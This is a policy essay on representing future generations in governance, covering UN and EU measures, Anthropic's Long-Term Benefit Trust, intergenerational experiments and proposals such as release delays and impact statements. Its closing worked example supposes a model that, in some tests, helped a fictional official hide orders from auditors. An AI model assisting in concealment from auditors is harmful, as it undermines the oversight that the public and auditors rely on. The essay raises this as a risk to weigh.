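Leaders also took note of a proposal for a Special Envoy for Future Generations, who would press for long-term thinking across the UN. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) reports that weeks after the summit, a senior official expected the appointment "in the coming weeks". In June 2025 the UN's budget committee declined to fund the post. Officials have written its terms of reference, but the UN's progress page for this promise, *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the organization's finances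 and reforms.

Less visible work has continued. Tilbury, Gibraltar's former commissioner for future generations, describes a planned network of UN staff responsible for the subject and a group of supportive countries that Jamaica and the Netherlands convened. The General Assembly will review the Declaration in 2028, using a report from the Secretary-General. In early 2026 the United Nations' *Paragraph 32(c)* still listed the collection of material for that report as "Not started". Some governments have acted on their own. SOIF's *One year in practice* gives the example of the Dutch "Generation Test", which checks how policies affect different generations.

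The European Union moved faster, adopting a strategy on intergenerational fairness on 5 March 2026. The European Commission's *Commission presents first ever Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) links the strategy to the UN Declaration. The Commission promises to use forecasts and impact assessments more systematically, screen major proposals for their effects on young people, and create an index of fairness between generations. One commissioner, Glenn Micallef, is responsible for the subject. Euronews' *European Commission presents intergenerational fairness strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy is not binding.

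At the strategy's launch, the commissioners imagined a chair at the table for "those not yet born, or those too young to speak for themselves" (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Mînzatu and Commissioner Micallef*). These two groups have different needs. A teenager can answer a survey, join a protest and vote within a few years. Much of the strategy concerns housing, jobs and education, which matter to teenagers now and only indirectly to people born in 2100. According to the European Policy Centre's *Glenn Micallef launches EU strategy to empower future generations*, Micallef later admitted that the hardest part of drafting the strategy was agreeing on what intergenerational fairness means.

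Campaigners had wanted a commissioner specifically for future generations. JESC, a Jesuit center in Brussels and one of the groups behind that campaign, welcomed the result in its *Intergenerational Fairness Strategy* as "a cautious first step". The Commission will report on its progress in early 2028, a few months before the UN review. Neither the strategy nor the Declaration has created a body that can delay a decision or demand information on behalf of future generations.

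## How an AI developer could give future people a voice

A company can appoint a proxy for future generations without waiting for a parliament to do so. Anthropic's Trust has some of the features such a proxy needs, though Anthropic didn't create it to be one. Its members own no shares in the company, its stated purpose mentions the long term, and it has real power over the board.

### Who the trustees are

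Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Neil Buddy Shah and Kanika Bahl ran organizations that work on health and poverty. Jason Matheny led RAND, a policy research institute, and Paul Christiano had founded a center that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. Zach Robinson was running a charity in the effective altruism movement, where concern for the far future is common. Matheny's 2007 paper, *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, argued that the value of future generations could make preventing extinction very cost-effective.

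Only Shah, who chairs the Trust, is still a trustee. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined later. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, called Bernanke's appointment in July a heavyweight addition to a structure that critics still question. The newest trustee is the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The fifth seat has been open since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

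Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. It doesn't look like a body for future generations either. Anthropic expects Bernanke to advise on its economic research, and when Cuéllar joined, Anthropic quoted Shah on the need for trustees who understand competition between nations. Stubbs came closest to mentioning later generations when he said in a statement that he wanted to help "as a grandfather". That concern could easily extend to 2100, but any grandchildren he already has belong to a present generation, not a future one.

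The trustees now choose their own successors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the final prospectus lets them appoint new trustees by majority vote, after notice to the board's nominating committee. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit. Anthropic says the trustees consult the company about new members.

This keeps investors out of the process, but it gives little security to a trustee who often disagrees with the others. A Welsh commissioner serves seven years, while a trustee who objected to every launch could be gone within a year. Cuéllar's move raises another problem, because a trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason not to annoy its management, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar himself did anything improper. Requiring trustees to wait two years before joining the company would help.

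### Four seats, one of them conditional

The Trust's main power is over seats on Anthropic's seven-member board.

| Seats | Who elects the directors | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The Trust | None |
| One | The Trust | The board's nominating committee must consent |
| Three | Stockholders | The founders' company casts 50.1% of the votes |

The conditional seat matters because it can break a tie. The Associated Press reported that the Trust needs the committee's consent to fill this seat or remove its occupant, and that the founders will probably control the committee. One founder, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, is a member. If the committee refuses, it can put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The same applies when the Trust wants to remove that director without alleging misconduct.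 Employees vote through a special class of stock that excludes the co-founders, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026).

Suppose the trustees decide the board is rushing a dangerous launch. They can replace three directors with people who will vote to wait. The three directors the founders elect will probably vote to go ahead, so the decision depends on the seventh. If that director also favors the launch, the trustees need the committee's consent, or presumably the employees' support, to appoint someone else. The employees might well side with the trustees, since some of them joined because of the mission. But many also own stock, and the trustees would have to persuade people who have just spent a year building the model.

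An empty seat also helps the founders. Under the charter in force in early October, loops found, the chief executive could break a tie. One of the Trust's four seats was vacant at the time. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, held the other three.

The Trust has little power apart from these elections. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and they receive notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. But *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic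 hasn't disclosed. The powers Anthropic has described publicly don't include a veto. If the trustees do have one, it would matter a great deal whether it covers launches.

### Changing the Trust without the trustees

In a 2023 article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Anthropic's lawyers described three ways to amend the Trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. They could also agree on a change with the directors, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board, which it did this February. Finally, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

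That last route alarmed critics. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not revealing how large the majority must be. With a 60% threshold, a few big investors could quickly strip the trustees of their powers if they held most of the votes, while a 95% threshold would leave the trustees fairly safe. In the pre-listing charter, loops found no provision that let stockholders override the Trust and inferred that the mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

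The listing may have made an investor revolt less likely. The founders' single share now carries 50.1% of the general vote, and Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside holders, own stock with no vote on general matters. If the founders' votes count toward the majority needed to change the Trust, no group of investors can reach that majority without them, and the founders already hold more than half the votes they would need. Only the agreement could show whether their votes count, and the public can't read it, so outsiders can't tell how easily the Trust, future people's best-placed potential proxy, could be changed.

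The founders' power ends, under the filing, once most of them have left, and KSL reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point. But if advanced AI arrives as soon as Anthropic expects, the decisions that matter most to people in 2200 could come while the founders are still in charge.

### How strong the case for the Trust is

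In arguing for the Trust, Anthropic says that company boards normally face pressure to pursue profit, even when the law would let them consider other people. Stockholders elect directors and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors in stock. Anthropic wanted most of its directors to also answer to someone with no money at stake, and described the result as "a different kind of stockholder".

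That reasoning applies well to future people, who can't buy shares or boycott a product. The trustees could also have influence without winning any disputes. A director who knows that the Trust can replace her may think harder about a launch, much as Israeli ministers consulted a commissioner who could delay their bills.

In the same Associated Press report, Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, argues that the trustees have only limited power to hold Anthropic accountable. Trustees who disagree with the directors must go to the effort of removing them, and may be unable to remove a majority. This seems right for any single launch, because replacing a director is slow and public, and millions of people could be using the model before the trustees find a successor.

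A defender could answer that the seven founders care about the mission more than outside investors do, so their control is good for later generations too. That may be true, but the argument relies on trusting the founders, and Anthropic created the Trust because it thought good intentions needed a check. In 2023 Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wasn't ready to offer it as an example for others to copy.

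The trustees have no instruction to consider future people in particular. If they read "humanity" as present people only, they could ignore everyone born after 2100 and still fully do their job.

### Giving the next group a negotiator

A trustee who did have that instruction might change nothing, since the other people making the decision would still have their own interests. Yoshio Kamijo, Asuka Komiya and colleagues tested this in the laboratory in *Negotiating with the future* (2017). They had people in Japan play a game in groups of three, with each group standing for one generation. Each group chose between an option that paid its members more but reduced what the next group could earn, and one that paid them less but left the next group as well off as they had been.

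In some groups, one of the three members had to negotiate with the other two on behalf of the groups that would play later. Of the groups with such a negotiator, 60% chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% of those without one.

The negotiator had no veto or extra vote, so the effect came from persuasion, or from embarrassment at taking money from people whose spokesman was present. Even so, about 40% still took the larger payment.

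The method doesn't work equally well everywhere. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2017) tried it in Bangladesh and found that a single negotiator made little difference among city dwellers. They had more success with a procedure called "future ahead and back". Everyone in the group first imagined being in the next generation and wrote down what they would want from the present one, then returned to their own position to decide. If that result holds for company boards, asking every director to spend an hour in the role of a future person would work better than assigning the role to one director.

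### Voting to leave something behind

In *Cooperating with the future*, Oliver Hauser, David Rand and colleagues (2014) had five players share a pool of 100 units, from which each could take up to 20. The pool refills for the next five players if the group takes no more than 50 in total, so taking 10 each is fair and sustainable. If the group takes more, every later group gets nothing.

When players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool, often within a generation or two. About two-thirds of them took 10 or less, so most people were willing to cooperate. But if four players take 10 and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60, which is enough to destroy the pool.

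The researchers then let the players vote. Each proposed an amount, and everybody received the median (middle) of the five proposals. If three players propose 10 and two propose 20, the median is 10, the group takes 50 and the pool survives. With this rule, the groups consistently preserved the pool. Voting restrained the greedy minority and reassured players who were willing to hold back only if others did the same.

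The researchers also tested a version in which the vote bound only three of the five players. The other two could still take 20 each, and voting no longer protected the pool.

That version resembles the AI industry more than the successful one does. A board can vote to bind its own company, but competitors can still take as much risk as they like. The experiment gives some support to Anthropic's preference for an industry-wide slowdown. It also suggests that many competitors would hold back if they knew that everyone had to.

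Neither game tests whether people will make sacrifices for those not yet born. The later players were already alive, and the amounts of money were small. If the pool was destroyed, the later players were left with an empty account, whereas human extinction would leave no later players. The games are therefore more informative about reading 2, which counts whoever lives later as part of humanity, than about reading 3, which also counts people who may never exist.

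### Residents of 2060

Several Japanese towns have used the negotiator idea for real planning, under the name "Future Design". The best-known is Yahaba, in the north of the main island. Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues (2019) described how the town drew up policies for 2060 with groups of residents. Some groups planned as themselves, while others imagined living in 2060 at their present age and planned from there.

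Present-day residents tended to start from current complaints and work forward, while the imagined residents of 2060 were more willing to take on difficult projects whose benefits would come slowly. More than half of the measures in the joint list the two groups negotiated came from the imagined future residents. In a later project in the town, Hara, Kitakaji and colleagues (2021) had the same people take both roles in turn and found that playing the future role affected how participants thought about the present.

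Supporters also credit this approach with Yahaba's decision to raise its water charges by about 6% to renew old pipes. People rarely agree to higher bills, so this is more impressive than stated good intentions. But nobody ran the same discussions in a similar town without asking participants to take the role of future residents. Residents who spend several evenings learning how old their pipes are might agree to pay more anyway.

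Yahaba's residents also knew a lot about what they were deciding, because a town in 2060 will still need clean water and roads. A person asked to imagine life after the launch of a superintelligence has much less knowledge to draw on.

### A trustee or director for later generations

The simplest step for Anthropic would be to fill the vacant seat on the Trust with someone whose job is to consider later generations. This would not require changing the charter. Three of the four current trustees could approve it, and it is already normal for trustees to have a specialty.

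The brief would have to be fairly exact, because an instruction such as "consider the interests of future generations" would leave the trustee free to promote whatever she already believed. A better brief would name a few harms for her to consider that almost anyone in 2150 would want to avoid, such as extinction, a regime that nobody can remove, or an AI system that nobody can correct. It should also state whether she speaks only for whoever lives later or also for people whom extinction would prevent from existing.

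The trustee's weakness is that she wouldn't be in the room for the decision, as the negotiator was in the Japanese game, because trustees don't sit on the board. The Trust could instead give the brief to one of the directors it elects, who would see the evidence before a launch and could vote. A director also owes duties to the company and its stockholders, so she couldn't act only for people in 2150. I would still expect her to do more for them than a trustee who learned about the launch a week later.

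### A statement before each major release

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) already describes how well the company serves its mission. Anthropic plans to update the report every year, and it ends with a commentary from the Trust. The report's five goals include developing powerful AI "without severe, irreversible harms", which could matter more to later generations than to anyone else. Another goal is that AI's benefits reach "people everywhere", which refers to place rather than time.

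An AI developer could publish a short statement two weeks before each major release. This could do more than an annual report, which comes too late to affect a launch. In it, the company would estimate how the launch changes the risk of extinction and lock-in, how a delay would harm patients and other users, and which effects would be irreversible. The board would sign the statement and say whose interests it had counted, including whether it had left out everyone not yet born.

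Companies can easily produce documents like this without much thought. Wales has had trouble with "tick-box exercises", and a developer could describe every risk as "very low" without assessing it. Numerical estimates would help, because outsiders can dispute them and compare them with what happens. Some details would have to stay secret, especially those that could help someone misuse the model, but an outside reviewer could read the full version.

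### A power to delay

A developer could also give a representative of future generations the right to delay each model's release once, for a fixed period, while she writes an opinion. The board would have to answer the opinion but could then release the model anyway. Israel's commissioner for future generations had roughly this power, which made the commissioner worth consulting.

Delaying a launch can do harm. About 5.1 million people die every 30 days, so if a model would eventually prevent one death in a thousand, holding it back for a month would result in about 5,000 more deaths. For a model that mostly helps people write software, the harm might be close to zero. The person with the power to delay a launch should therefore have to explain why that particular launch could do lasting damage.

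The board could grant the power through a simple policy, but it could also withdraw that policy if it became inconvenient. Putting the power in the charter would be safer. The founders' company controls the general stockholder vote, so the founders could normally protect such a provision or help repeal it.

### A citizens' panel with future roles

A developer could copy Yahaba more directly. It might recruit 60 people at random from several countries, ask half of them to imagine that they live in 2100, and have the two groups negotiate a recommendation. Anthropic could afford this, since it has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation.

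Time is a bigger obstacle, because a developer may release several models in the months residents can spend discussing water pipes. A panel would suit recurring questions, such as how much risk of lock-in would justify a three-month delay. The board could then apply the panel's answer to each launch.

The panel might also overlook the risk of extinction, because everyone in the future half plays a person who is alive in 2100. They might ask for cheaper energy or better schools and forget that the people they play might never exist. The organizers could correct for this by including a scenario in which humanity has died out by 2100.

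### AI models that simulate later people

A language model could play a resident of 2150 at any time for very little money, and a thousand copies could each play a different resident. But their answers might not tell the developer anything about the people who will actually live then.

Models can imitate living people to some extent. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park, Carolyn Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model. Its imitations matched the participants' answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

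Later results were less encouraging. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Tianyi Peng, George Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with their simulated versions in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation was only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The simulated people also varied less than the real ones, a serious fault in a proxy for billions of people who will disagree with one another.

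Those researchers could check their simulations against the people being simulated, but nobody can interview a resident of 2150. The nearest substitute is to test whether a model trained only on old texts can predict what later people came to value. *ProgressGym* (Tianyi Qiu, Yang Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides tools for a similar test, using nine centuries of text and 18 models trained on different periods. If a model trained on nothing written after 1850 predicted some of the moral views of 1950, that would justify a little more confidence in predictions about 2150. Even then, the next century may differ from this one in ways that no earlier century did.

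The greatest danger is that the developer would shape the views of the proxy it consults. It trains the model, chooses the instructions and decides what kind of 2150 to describe. If the description begins with a world in which AI has cured most diseases, the simulated residents will probably approve of the company's early launch. They could add, correctly, that they would never have been born if it had waited. A developer could get this approval without intending to cheat, because its model has learned from the company's own ideas about a good future.

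The danger would be smaller if an outside group wrote the scenarios, ran them on several companies' models and published every transcript, including the hostile ones. It would also be wiser to ask the simulated residents what is wrong with their lives than whether they approve of the launch. A simulation used that way might help a board notice a problem it had overlooked, but the residents' answers should not count as votes.

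### One release under two of these options

Suppose a developer has built a model that can do most of the work of a government office. Hospitals also want it, and the staff expect it to save 100 lives a day there. But in 6 of 300 tests, it helped a fictional official hide orders from auditors. The safety team could fix this in 90 days, and guesses that launching without the fix would raise the chance of a lasting tyranny after 2100 by 0.01 percentage points.

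If 100 billion people would live under such a regime over a thousand years, the fix spares 10 million of them on average. Waiting means 9,000 more people die in the hospitals. A board that counts only present people should therefore launch now, while one that also counts future people should wait. That holds even if the second board treats life under the regime as only a tenth as bad as an early death and suspects that the team's guess is a hundred times too high.

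If a rule requires an impact statement, the company publishes these figures two weeks before the launch. Researchers fairly criticize the 0.01 figure, since nobody knows how to measure it. A hospital association points out that its members don't need the features that let the model run a government office. The board could respond by launching a limited version for hospitals first. It could also acknowledge the comments and launch the full version on schedule, leaving a record of what it knew.

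Suppose instead that a director who represents later generations can hold the release for up to 90 days. She asks for the same limited version, and the company has a reason to listen because it can't sell anything until she agrees or the 90 days run out. If the engineers need 20 days to separate the two versions, the hospitals lose 2,000 lives to the delay instead of 9,000, and the government version waits for the fix.

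Her position is harder to defend if a competitor releases an equally capable model on day 30 without fixing the same flaw. Governments that want to hide orders from auditors can then buy that model, and holding back the government version protects far fewer people in 2150. She might still refuse to release it, hoping buyers will prefer a model auditors can trust, but she would have to explain to the board why 60 more days would make a difference.
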